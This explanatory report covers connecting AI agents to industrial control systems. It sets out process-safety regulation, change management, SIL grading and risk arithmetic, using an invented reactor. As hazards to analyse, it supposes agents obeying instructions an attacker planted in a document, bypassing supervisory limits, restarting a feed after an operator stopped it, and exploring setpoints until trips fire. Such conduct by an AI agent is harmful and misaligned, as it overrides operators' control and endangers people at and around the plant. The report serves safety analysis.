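# AI control of industrial plants and power grids: the rules that restrict it and how an agent could be authorised

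## Industrial control systems and the points where an AI agent can connect

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers and networks that run physical processes, such as the reactions in a chemical plant, the filling lines in a factory and the flow of power across a grid. They belong to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles documents and payments. Fixed control programs and trained operators make most of the decisions in these systems, but researchers and software vendors have begun to connect AI agents to them. An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and can carry them out through other systems. With the right connection, it could open a valve or change the temperature of a reactor.

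A plant operator cannot simply install an AI agent and see how it performs. Errors in operational technology (OT) can injure people, spoil products or cut off electricity, and separate rules on process safety, equipment certification, product quality and grid reliability require evidence before anyone changes how a plant runs. Those rules apply to particular parts of a control system, so which ones apply to an agent depends largely on where it connects.

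This example uses an invented plant and illustrative numbers. A pharmaceutical company makes a medicine ingredient in a stirred steel reactor. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries away. Staff run the reactor at 65 °C and have approval to operate between 60 and 70 °C; outside that range, the batch may not meet its specification. At 85 °C an automatic trip stops the reaction, whatever the operators or the control computer are doing. A relief valve on top of the vessel opens if the pressure gets too high.

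### One loop, from sensor to valve

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control loop as having three parts. A sensor measures a physical property of the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

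At the reactor the controller is a PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches. It works in a repeating scan, which *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents with access to PLCs, describes as input, compute, output: read the sensors, evaluate the control logic with its stored state and the operator's settings, send new commands. The calculation itself is usually a short formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

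valve opening = base value + Kp × error + Ki × (error summed over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the gap between measurement and setpoint. Engineers tune the three K constants to the equipment. If the probe reads 66.2 °C against a setpoint of 65 °C, and Kp is 5 percentage points per degree, the first term opens the cooling valve by another 6 percentage points.

This loop doesn't need AI. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), which proposes language-model control, describes conventional architectures as highly effective at numerical regulation but weak at taking on new operating intent quickly. An agent could therefore connect one level up, where it would choose the setpoint. Control engineers already nest loops this way, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint for an inner one. An agent that changes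 the reactor setpoint from 65 to 67 °C acts as an outer loop, and the PLC controls to the new setpoint as it did to the old one.

### From the PLC to the business network

Operators monitor the reactor through a human-machine interface, the screen on which they read temperatures and enter setpoints. The screen connects to supervisory software. A site such as a refinery or a pharmaceutical plant often has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers. Grids, pipelines and water networks that cover long distances use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets a control centre monitor and command many remote controllers. In one NIST example, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new setpoints.

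Engineers commonly arrange these systems in the Purdue model, a stack of levels numbered 0 to 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. The third column below covers the invented plant.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At the reactor | Examples of AI use from CISA |
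|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature probe, cooling valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC running the temperature loop | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies on the spot |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The display where staff enter 65 °C | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
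| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), production-management software | Temperature history of every batch | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Orders, planning, analysis of exported data | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Vendors are already moving language models to lower levels. Inductive Automation, which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced a module that gives AI systems access to tag data (the named variables of a plant), databases and configuration tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. paul-griffith (2026) announced an "early access"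 preview that February in *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*, a thread on the company's forum. Ignition's users can write their own tools for the module in Python, so a plant's engineers decide, through the tools they expose, whether an agent can only read a reactor's temperature or also change its setpoint.

At level 1, network clients can reach a PLC's variables directly. *PLCBench* notes that labels differ between devices, so a pump command that has a name on one controller may have only a register number on another. An agent writing to registers could put a value in the wrong place, and it would bypass any limits engineers had built into the supervisory software. The benchmark sensibly records digital transactions separately from the physical process, since a PLC can accept a command without the valve moving.

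Instead of issuing live commands, an agent can write control logic for engineers to load into a controller. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used language models to write graphical control logic from plain-language requirements. On 10 control descriptions and 65 test cases, the system made 98.6% of the connections correctly on its own, and the team, which works for the automation company ABB, estimates that it saved 94 to 96% of the labour. The evaluation was not independent, since ABB was testing a workflow for its own products, and even one wrong connection can matter. But engineers can inspect and simulate written logic before loading it, which they cannot do with a live command that an agent issues overnight.

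### The safety instrumented system

Everything described so far is part of ordinary control, which keeps the process where the operators want it. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. Each task it performs, such as "stop the feed at 85 °C", is a safety function. A demand occurs when the process reaches such a limit and the function has to act.

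The safe state is often a shutdown, but some equipment may have to keep running. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes passive actions, such as isolating equipment or removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor. The reactor needs both, so its trip closes the raw material feed, opens the cooling valve fully and keeps the stirrer turning. Cutting all power would leave a hot, reacting liquid with no cooling. HSE therefore counts the water and electricity that an active measure depends on as part of the protection system.

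The two systems are kept separate because a fault in a shared part can disable both at once. If the PLC and the trip used the same temperature probe, and the probe stuck at 64 °C, the PLC would close the cooling valve to warm the vessel. The vessel would overheat, and the trip would not activate because its reading would still be 64 °C. Some modern designs let the safety system exchange information with the ordinary control system, but NIST notes that they must still meet the same safety standard, IEC 61511.

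HSE's guidance also limits the reliability that a company can claim for a control system that is not safety-related. The claimed failure rate can be no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years of continuous running. If the company relies on a lower rate to show that its risk is tolerable, the control system becomes safety-related and has to meet much stricter requirements. On this criterion, those requirements would apply to an AI agent whose vendor argues that it controls the reactor more safely than the limit allows.

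Safety functions carry a grade, the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The International Electrotechnical Commission, the standards body behind the scheme, stresses in its overview of the subject that a SIL belongs to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve (IEC (2022) uses the phrase "a property of a safety function"). The standards express each grade in two ways:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
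|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first measure suits functions that act at most once a year, and the hourly rate suits functions that continuously keep the process safe. The process-industry standard permits either measure for functions that act on demand more than once a year. IEC gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about once in 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would cut that to about once in 800 years.

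The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, works through a typical safety function: three pressure sensors, at least two of which must agree, a logic unit, and two valves, at least one of which must close. The calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777, assuming yearly tests and an allowance for parts of the same type failing together. Raising that allowance by half for the parts used in groups of three lowers the factor to 717, and allowing for tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. All three results fall in the SIL 2 band. The valves contribute about four-fifths of the failure probability, and the electronics almost none.

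For an AI agent, the most important number is the demand rate, which is how often the safety function is called on to act, and it is set outside the safety system. The rate of dangerous events equals the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the safety function fails on demand. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a drum that collects gas for a flare, protected by an instrumented valve and, behind it, a mechanical pressure device. At 2 demands a year, the instrumented function can be allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 200. At 20 demands a year, the limit is 1 in 2,000, and the requirement rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

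The reactor's trip works the same way. If it fails on 1 demand in 200 and the temperature reaches the 85 °C limit once in ten years, the trip will fail to stop an overheating reactor about once in 2,000 years. If an agent pushes the temperature to the limit once a year, that will happen about once in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of AI

"AI control" can refer to at least three kinds of system. The oldest is a conventional optimiser that uses a learned model. Engineers fit the model to past batches so that it predicts, say, the yield at each temperature, and a search algorithm then finds the temperature between 60 and 70 °C with the highest predicted yield. Engineers write the limits into the program as explicit constraints that a reviewer can read. The weak point is the learned model, which can be badly wrong for conditions that the past batches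 didn't cover.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning does not search for the best command while it runs. During training, usually in a simulator, an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the controller to increase that reward. This produces a fixed function that turns readings into commands, often fast enough to replace the PID formula. Unless engineers add a separate limit, a rule such as "stay below 70 °C" is only a penalty used in training, and no code enforces it.

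An agent built on a large language model takes in text, including instructions, sensor readings and manuals, and produces text that other software converts into actions. It can follow a request such as "favour purity over speed on this batch", which the other two cannot do without new engineering. It is also less predictable because, according to CISA, engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can give different outputs.

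*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) reports closed-loop runs of such agents on a physical greenhouse, comparing a model that worked from its prompt alone with versions that could query a database or a predictive model. The work aims to reduce the expertise needed for control design, in which engineers now choose a model of the process, write down objectives and constraints, tune the controller and validate it under disturbances. A language model may well shorten the first three tasks, but engineers would still have to validate the controller. This matters more in a reactor, because a greenhouse can tolerate control errors that a reactor cannot.

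Several designs avoid connecting the language model directly to the actuators. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, one component proposes a control action, a separate validator checks it, and a third component sends corrective hints if the check fails. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts a digital twin, a continuously updated software copy of the equipment, between the agents and the automation modules.

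### Five degrees of authority

What an AI agent is allowed to do matters more to a plant than the kind of model it uses. An agent with read access can summarise the reactor's temperature history. An agent that advises can also recommend a setpoint, such as 67 °C, which an operator enters if they agree. At the next level, the agent prepares the command, which is sent only after a person approves it. An agent that acts within limits sends its own setpoints, but independent non-learned software (a command checker) rejects any outside 60 to 70 °C. An agent that acts freely could request 78 °C, leaving the trip and the relief valve as the only automatic barriers.

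Letting an agent advise operators as well as read data is often harmless, but an operator who has accepted two hundred good recommendations may not examine the next one closely. The same can happen when an operator has to approve the agent's proposals. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10, and on 1 in 100 at best. Those figures concern responses to plant events, which is a different task from approving proposals, but they give little reason to treat approval as a strong barrier.

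*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) applies a coarser scale from the European aviation regulator EASA to industrial safety systems. Its three levels are AI that assists people, AI that collaborates with them, and AI that operates autonomously. The last level is too broad for a plant because it would put an agent restricted to 60–70 °C in the same class as one with no restrictions.

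### Why trial and error is not harmless here

Software developers can learn by trial and error because a program that fails on a test machine does no lasting damage, and they can restore the old version and rerun the test a thousand times in a morning. A failure in a reactor can do lasting damage, and operators can't restore the earlier state or repeat the test quickly. A reactor running 12-hour batches continuously completes about 730 a year, so a learning method that needed 100,000 attempts would take about 137 years.

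The effects also arrive late. Suppose an agent raises the setpoint from 65 to 68 °C and sees almost no change for five minutes, because the steel and several tonnes of liquid have to warm first. If it responds by raising the setpoint twice more, the effects add up, and the temperature overshoots after the last command.

Above a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. Suppose the reaction releases 50 kW at 65 °C and, by a chemist's rule of thumb, doubles its rate with every 10 °C, so that it releases 200 kW at 85 °C. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water. With water at 25 °C and the valve fully open, the jacket can remove 200 kW at 65 °C and 300 kW at 85 °C. Heat release overtakes cooling near 93 °C. Above that, no command to the cooling valve can stop the temperature from climbing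 until the raw material runs out or the vessel vents. The trip at 85 °C leaves a margin of about 8 degrees for sensor delay and the time the valves take to close.

NIST warns that rebooting a component is routine in office IT but usually unacceptable in OT, where owners must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Failures can also spread across a grid. In NIST's example, a fault in the microwave links that carry a utility's SCADA traffic leaves the control centre without monitoring or control. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes widespread blackouts that can reach refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

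A British study of 34 incidents, cited by the IEC, suggests where mistakes in conventional control systems come from, although the sample is small. It traced 44% of the incidents to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. The remaining 20% came from changes people made after the plant was already running. Management of change, the documented review and approval that a hazardous plant requires before anyone alters it, is meant to prevent those failures.

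## Plant safety rules: hazard analysis and approval of changes

In the United States, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires a plant that holds enough of a dangerous chemical to analyse its hazards, write down its operating limits and review changes before making them. The rule dates from 1992, and its current text is in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. No clause deals with AI, so an agent comes under the rule in the same way as a new type of pump or a revised control program.

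### Which plants the law covers

Whether the OSHA rule covers a process depends on which chemicals it holds and in what quantity. An appendix to the rule lists more than 100 chemicals with a threshold for each, from 100 pounds of phosgene to 15,000 pounds of methyl chloride. The rule also applies to a process with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable liquid whose flashpoint, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite, is below 37.8 °C. If the invented reactor held 5 tonnes of toluene, a solvent with a flashpoint of about 4 °C, the rule would apply. With 4 tonnes and no connected vessels to add to the total, the rule would not apply on the basis of flammability, although the same reaction could still run away.

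The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, the risk management programme, to protect people outside the plant. Toluene is not on the programme's list of substances, so the reactor as described would come under OSHA alone. If the process also held enough of a listed substance, such as ammonia, and a release could reach the public, the plant would fall into EPA's strictest tier. The eCFR rules for that tier repeat OSHA's clauses on change and pre-startup review almost word for word.

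EPA's rules are unsettled in 2026. The agency added requirements in 2024, most of which take effect on 10 May 2027. They include outside audits after an accidental release, root-cause investigations, and backup power for equipment that monitors for releases. They also require that a qualified operator have the authority to shut down a process, partly or completely, when a catastrophic release is possible. Letting an agent restart the feed after an operator had stopped it would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

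EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed in February to revise the 2024 additions. This would be the latest of several reversals. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of a 2017 expansion never took effect, a 2019 rule rescinded or modified parts of it, and the 2024 rule restored many of them. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that the firm expected a final rule later in the year. The proposal matters little to an operator planning for an agent, because it would bring EPA's requirements closer to OSHA's, which already include control of changes.

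The European Union's counterpart is the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town where a runaway reaction released dioxin in 1976. The directive sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Five tonnes of toluene would not bring a site under the directive, but a pharmaceutical site may hold other substances that would. Every covered operator needs a written policy for preventing major accidents. Operators in the upper tier must also have a safety management system that includes procedures for planning modifications, and must send the national authority a safety report.

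Under Seveso III, if a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review its policy, management system and safety report, update them where necessary, and tell the authority about the updates before going ahead. Under OSHA's rule, a company approves its own changes without having to notify the agency first, but it must be able to show its records to an inspector afterwards.

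### Hazard analysis and written limits

Under the OSHA rule, a company first compiles written information about the process, including safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and an evaluation of the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must then state the limits, what happens beyond them, and how to correct or avoid a deviation. The company must certify every year that the procedures are current. The reactor's written limits are 60 and 70 °C.

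A team then analyses the hazards, using one of several recognised methods. Chemical plants most commonly use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team goes through the plant section by section and combines each variable with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "no". For each combination it records the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards. For example, "more temperature" in the reactor leads to a runaway reaction, and the safeguards are the trip at 85 °C and the relief valve.

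An agent adds causes to almost every line of such a study. The table gives an illustrative extract.

| Deviation | Cause without an agent | Cause the agent adds | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More temperature | Cooling valve sticks, or the PLC fails | Agent raises the setpoint again before the vessel has responded to the first change | Trip at 85 °C, relief valve |
| Less temperature | Probe reads too high | Agent lowers the setpoint to favour purity; raw material builds up unreacted and reacts all at once when the vessel warms | Lower limit on the setpoint |
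| Unsteady temperature | Badly tuned PID constants | Agent keeps moving between 60 and 70 °C, with every step inside the limits | Operator's attention |
| Wrong target | Operator mistypes the setpoint | Agent writes to the wrong register, or follows instructions that an attacker planted in a document | Limits in the supervisory software, if the agent's commands pass through it |

The last line involves a deliberate act, which older hazard studies often left to the IT department. In slides for a NIST workshop on AI in manufacturing, Belliardi (2026) described cyber security as a necessary part of the overall hazard analysis.

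OSHA requires the team to have expertise in engineering and process operations, and to include at least one employee who knows the particular process and one member who knows the analysis method. It doesn't require anyone who understands learned models. A team without such a person could still study the cooling valve competently, but would probably miss some of the causes in the third column. The team must repeat the analysis at least every five years, but vendors replace AI models more often than that, so most of the analysis of an agent has to happen in the review of each change.

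### A change request for the agent

The OSHA rule requires written procedures for managing any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification, such as a new probe of the same type. Connecting an agent to the reactor's setpoint is plainly a change. A nonmandatory appendix in the eCFR gives examples of changes that include computer program revisions, experimentation, and changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality.

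The appendix also lets operators keep the process safe within established limits without a review. An agent would have some of the same freedom. Once the company has approved an agent that chooses setpoints between 60 and 70 °C, a move from 65 to 67 °C needs no separate paperwork, while a move to 72 °C needs a fresh review. The company has to examine in advance the arrangement that produces the moves, and the rule lists five matters that the procedures must address before any change.

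The request starts with the technical basis for the change. For the reactor, engineers would explain why a variable setpoint should improve on a constant 65 °C, which past batches support that claim, and which version of the model they intend to connect. They would also describe where the agent sends its setpoint and what the PLC does if the agent stops responding. A vendor's figures from other plants are weak evidence because they do not describe this vessel, its chemistry or its cooling system.

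The request is most likely to fail at the next step, which is assessing how the change affects safety and health. The team reopens the hazard study, adds causes like those in the table, and recalculates how often the safety functions will have to act.

The operating procedures also need to tell operators who may switch the agent off, which setpoint the reactor then returns to, and what to do if the agent proposes 69 °C while the batch is foaming. The appendix advises that instructions for computerised control describe the logic of the software, because operators may not otherwise be able to see it. Engineers can describe the logic of a PID loop in one line, but nobody can describe a large language model's logic in the same sense. The nearest substitute is to describe the agent's inputs, the commands it may send and the conditions that cut it off, though this doesn't explain why the agent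 sends a particular command.

The request must state the necessary time period for the change. A company might ask for eight weeks, after which the setpoint goes back to 65 °C unless another review approves a longer period. An open-ended request would be legal but would need stronger evidence.

The last of the five matters is authorisation, and the rule lets the employer decide who signs. For a complex change, the appendix suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. For a minor and well-understood change, one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. Giving an agent control over a reactor is a complex change, and a company that approved it by checklist would have trouble defending the decision after an accident.

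After approval and before the reactor restarts, the company has to inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose jobs the change affects. If the change alters the process safety information, which includes instrument diagrams, safe limits and safety systems, staff must update that information and carry out a pre-startup safety review. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place and training is complete. For an agent, the specification check has to confirm that the installed model is the version the team reviewed.

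### A model that keeps learning

The request above describes a fixed model. Suppose instead that the agent updates itself after every batch, so that by March it behaves differently from the version the team approved in January. If every update counts as a change that needs review, a plant running two batches a day would need two reviews a day, which no plant could carry out properly.

A company can reasonably argue that a learning controller and its later updates are a single change. Control engineers have long used controllers that retune their own constants within fixed bounds, and plants approve the retuning together with the controller. The company would likewise review the learning method, the data it uses and the limits on its output, and treat updates inside those limits as normal operation. It could also write a specification such as "chooses setpoints between 60 and 70 °C and moves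 them by no more than 1 °C in 30 minutes". Any later version that met the specification would then count as a replacement in kind.

But such a specification leaves out most of what matters about the model. An updated agent could hold the reactor at 60 °C while raw material accumulates, then raise the temperature by 1 °C every half hour as the material reacts, and every command would satisfy the specification. A self-tuning PID loop can misbehave too, but it has three constants, and engineers can work out what happens at the extremes of each. They can't do that for a model with millions of parameters. Evidence from the January version applies to the March version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

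Whether each model update needs its own review should depend on what the safety case relies on. If the analysis shows that no sequence of permitted commands can take the reactor to a dangerous state, the model's behaviour affects only yield, and one approval can cover later updates. If the analysis assumes that the agent will behave sensibly, for example that it will rarely cause a trip, each update puts that assumption in doubt and needs its own review. The OSHA rule doesn't settle the question, but it requires the company to address the technical basis and safety impact "prior to any change", which a company can't do for an update whose content is still unknown.

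A company can freeze the model between reviews. The agent records every batch, engineers retrain it away from the plant each quarter, and a short review compares each new version with its predecessor on recorded data. The agent learns more slowly this way, but the loss is probably small for a process that has run at 65 °C for years.

Changes that don't look like learning can also alter an agent's commands, even if no one at the plant has touched the control system. A vendor may replace the model behind an online service without changing its name, or staff may edit the agent's standing instructions or add a manual to the documents it consults. The OSHA appendix advises employers to establish ways of detecting technical changes. For an agent, that would mean recording the exact model, instructions and documents in use and refusing to run any combination that the company has not approved.

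### Keeping control and protection separate

The process safety rule leaves the design of trips to good engineering practice, which for chemical plants usually means IEC 61511. A company does not have to build its ordinary control system to this standard, but if it doesn't, it must keep that system separate from the safety system. An agent on the control side may therefore read the safety system's status, but it should not be able to change the 85 °C limit or bypass or reset the trip.

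The standard also limits the reliability a company may claim for an ordinary control system. When the control system causes a dangerous event, the analysis can't assume a dangerous failure rate lower than the 10⁻⁵ per hour in HSE's guidance. When the control system is a safeguard, such as an interlock in the PLC that refuses high setpoints, the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. To claim more, it must build the safeguard to the standard. If a control system fault causes the event, the analysis can't count safeguards that the same fault would disable.

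These limits deliberately apply to a well-tested PID loop as much as to a language model, because control systems change often, many people have access to them, and their worst faults tend to be specification errors, which failure statistics don't capture. These reasons apply more strongly to an agent.

The 2026 version of the standard contains no new requirements, for AI or anything else. IEC (2026) lists five documents in the pack issued on 13 February, the newest of them from 2020. Part 1, which contains the requirements, is still the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. The previous pack contained the same five documents (IEC, 2024), so a company that met the standard in 2025 has nothing new to do.

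IEC 61511 was last substantially revised in 2016, and most of the added length was guidance. Iddir (2019), in *New IEC 61511 requirements*, counted about 80 pages in Part 1, slightly fewer than before, while Part 2 grew from 71 pages to about 203. Part 4, a technical report published as IEC (2020), explains the changes clause by clause. VDE (2021), which publishes the German version, describes the report as a response to the trend of sharing automation systems across several safety functions. Agents could push that trend further, since much of their commercial appeal is that one piece of software can connect to many systems.

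### Working out the risk

Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether the reactor has enough protection. They estimate how often an initial fault occurs, multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of the initial fault and of each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that the initial fault in the reactor is a control failure that overheats the vessel once in ten years, close to the standard's best allowed figure of one failure in about eleven years. The trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. For the trip, this is a rounder and more cautious figure than the 1 in 200 in the earlier example. The company's target for a ruptured vessel is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

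0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000

The reactor meets the target exactly, so there is nothing to spare for a new cause of overheating. Suppose the company connects an agent that explores, trying unfamiliar setpoints and rates of change to find out what they do, and that it causes ten trips a year. About 720 of the year's 730 batches would pass without a trip, so the agent's record might look good on a dashboard. The same sum now gives:

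10 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or 1 in 1,000

That is a hundred times the target, but this figure is too pessimistic, because simple multiplication stops working above about one demand a year. The trip's 1 in 100 comes from faults, such as a seized valve, that usually stay hidden until a test or a real demand. If the trip develops such a fault 0.02 times a year (once in 50 years) and staff test it yearly, each fault lasts half a year on average before a test finds it. The trip is therefore out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, which is the 1 in 100.

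With ten demands a year, a fault no longer stays hidden for six months. The next overheating exposes it within weeks, and, if the relief valve works, staff repair the trip. Each fault can therefore cause roughly one failed trip, and the reactor can't have more failed trips than the trip has faults. Multiplication gave 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 failed trips a year, five times the number of faults. The correct ceiling is the trip's own failure rate:

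0.02 per year × 0.01 = 0.0002 per year, or 2 in 10,000

The risk is still twenty times the target.

A single formula covers both cases. If faults arise at a rate λ, demands arrive at random at a rate D, and staff test the trip at intervals of T, then

failed trips per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives between the start of a fault and the next test. With λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, and after allowing for the relief valve, the results are:

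| Demands per year | Ruptures per 100,000 years, by multiplication | Ruptures per 100,000 years, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |

With ten demands a year, monthly testing lowers the figure only from 18 to about 6, still well above the target of 1. A better trip could meet the target, but it would have to fail dangerously only about once in 1,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 2. The present trip, at 0.02 failures a year, is in the SIL 1 band on the hourly scale. An interlock in the PLC that blocked high setpoints could cut the agent's ten demands a year to one at best, because the standard caps its credit at a factor of 10. That would still leave the reactor at seven times the target (middle row of the table).

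Even a well-behaved agent uses up some of the margin. If the analysts list it as a separate cause of overheating with the same failure rate as the PLC, the total rises to 0.2 failures a year and the risk to twice the target. They could instead treat the agent and the PLC as one control system and keep the figure of 0.1, but they would have to show that adding the agent had not made failures more likely. Watching an agent for a few months can't show that it fails no more than once in ten years. Most plausible designs therefore rely on a command checker built to the safety standard, or on an additional layer of protection, and treat the agent's good behaviour as an extra benefit.

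The sum also leaves out incident investigations. The OSHA rule requires a company to start investigating, within 48 hours, any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. Reactor overheating that only the trip stopped is arguably such an incident, so the agent's exploration could lead to ten investigations a year, each with its own team and written report.

### Whether the rules forbid experiments

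Under the OSHA rule, a company can run a trial on the reactor if it reviews the trial first, sets an end date and returns the plant to its original condition afterwards. The rule does not ban experiments, and its appendix names experimentation as one source of changes that need review. The rule also requires written procedures for "temporary operations" alongside normal running and shutdown, and the approval of a change must address how long it will last.

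The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that they tend to become permanent if nobody monitors the end date. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe, without calculating the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Temporary changes become permanent more easily in software, since an agent on an eight-week trial will still be running in the ninth week unless someone switches it off.

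An acceptable trial at the reactor might last four weeks, or about 56 batches. The agent would choose a setpoint of 62, 64, 66 or 68 °C at the start of each batch and leave it unchanged until the next. Operators could cancel its choice, any temperature above 72 °C would end the trial, and the setpoint would return to 65 °C on the last day. The company would learn how yield depends on temperature across most of the approved range. If it wanted data at 73 °C, it could request a separate review of a trial at that temperature, perhaps with extra staff on shift and a smaller charge in the vessel.

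The rules exclude reinforcement learning by trial and error, where the system discovers a limit by crossing it. No clause prohibits it by name, but the company could not complete the change request, because an honest entry under "impact on safety and health" would show a risk many times above its own target. Such learning has to take place in a simulator or a small laboratory vessel, well below the quantity thresholds. However, a small vessel is a poor guide to runaway reactions, because the reaction produces heat throughout the volume while heat escapes through the surface. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide has a tenth of the surface for each litre, so an agent that learned on a flask would have learned with far better cooling than the plant can provide.

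The quality of the review matters more than the wording of the rule. Under OSHA's rule, the people who approve a trial work for the company that wants it, and a compliance audit is required only every three years. The rule permits a careful company to run most of the experiments worth doing on a live reactor, but a careless company could approve an exploring agent with the same form and signatures.

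## Equipment certification and learned controllers

A company that approves its own changes still buys most of its safety equipment from other firms. The reactor's trip, for example, needs a temperature transmitter (the device that turns the probe's signal into a reading), a small safety computer and several valves. Manufacturers usually pay an independent body to assess such parts and pass the certificate on to the buyer. A functional safety certificate covers one version of one design under stated conditions of use. Learned controllers are hard to certify on those terms because their makers can't specify in detail how they will behave and often want to keep changing them.

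### What a functional safety certificate covers

Most of these certificates are based on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that use electronics or software. More specific standards are derived from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants. The IEC writes the standard but leaves product certification to organisations such as Germany's TÜVs, according to the technology consultancy Gofore (2025).

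A certificate for the transmitter would give failure rates for its hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous faults which the device's self-tests miss occur 50 times per billion hours. If staff test the transmitter every year, such a fault lasts half a year on average, so the probability that the transmitter has already failed when the trip needs it is:

50 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,600

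If staff test it only every five years, the figure rises to about 1 in 900. The test interval therefore matters as much as the hardware. The manufacturer sets out such conditions in a safety manual, along with limits on temperature, wiring and service life.

These failure rates leave out software errors, because a bug is present from the start and doesn't appear at random. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft for the standard's third edition, engineers cannot in general put a probability on such systematic failures. The standard instead lets a manufacturer claim the target failure rate if it has met every requirement on how to specify, design and test the product. Assessors therefore examine the manufacturer's working methods. For example, a checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) includes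 evidence that a software development plan exists, carries a revision number and has passed a review. The assessment results in a grade for systematic capability, from 1 to 4.

A certificate also identifies the exact hardware and software versions that the assessors examined. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so the certificate does not give the part a SIL of its own. A "SIL 3 controller" is one that a company may use in a SIL 3 function if the sensor, the valves and the company's own trip program also meet the requirements.

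### What happens when software or use changes

A certificate covers only the version the assessors examined. It remains valid for that version after a modification, but the modified product has no certificate. If the manufacturer of the safety computer releases new firmware, it has to show that the new version still meets the standard before the certificate can include it. IEC (2010), the current edition of the software part, also places requirements on any organisation that modifies safety software. In practice the organisation analyses what the change could affect, returns to the earliest development stage involved and repeats the work from there. The third edition adds requirements for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change has not broken something else.

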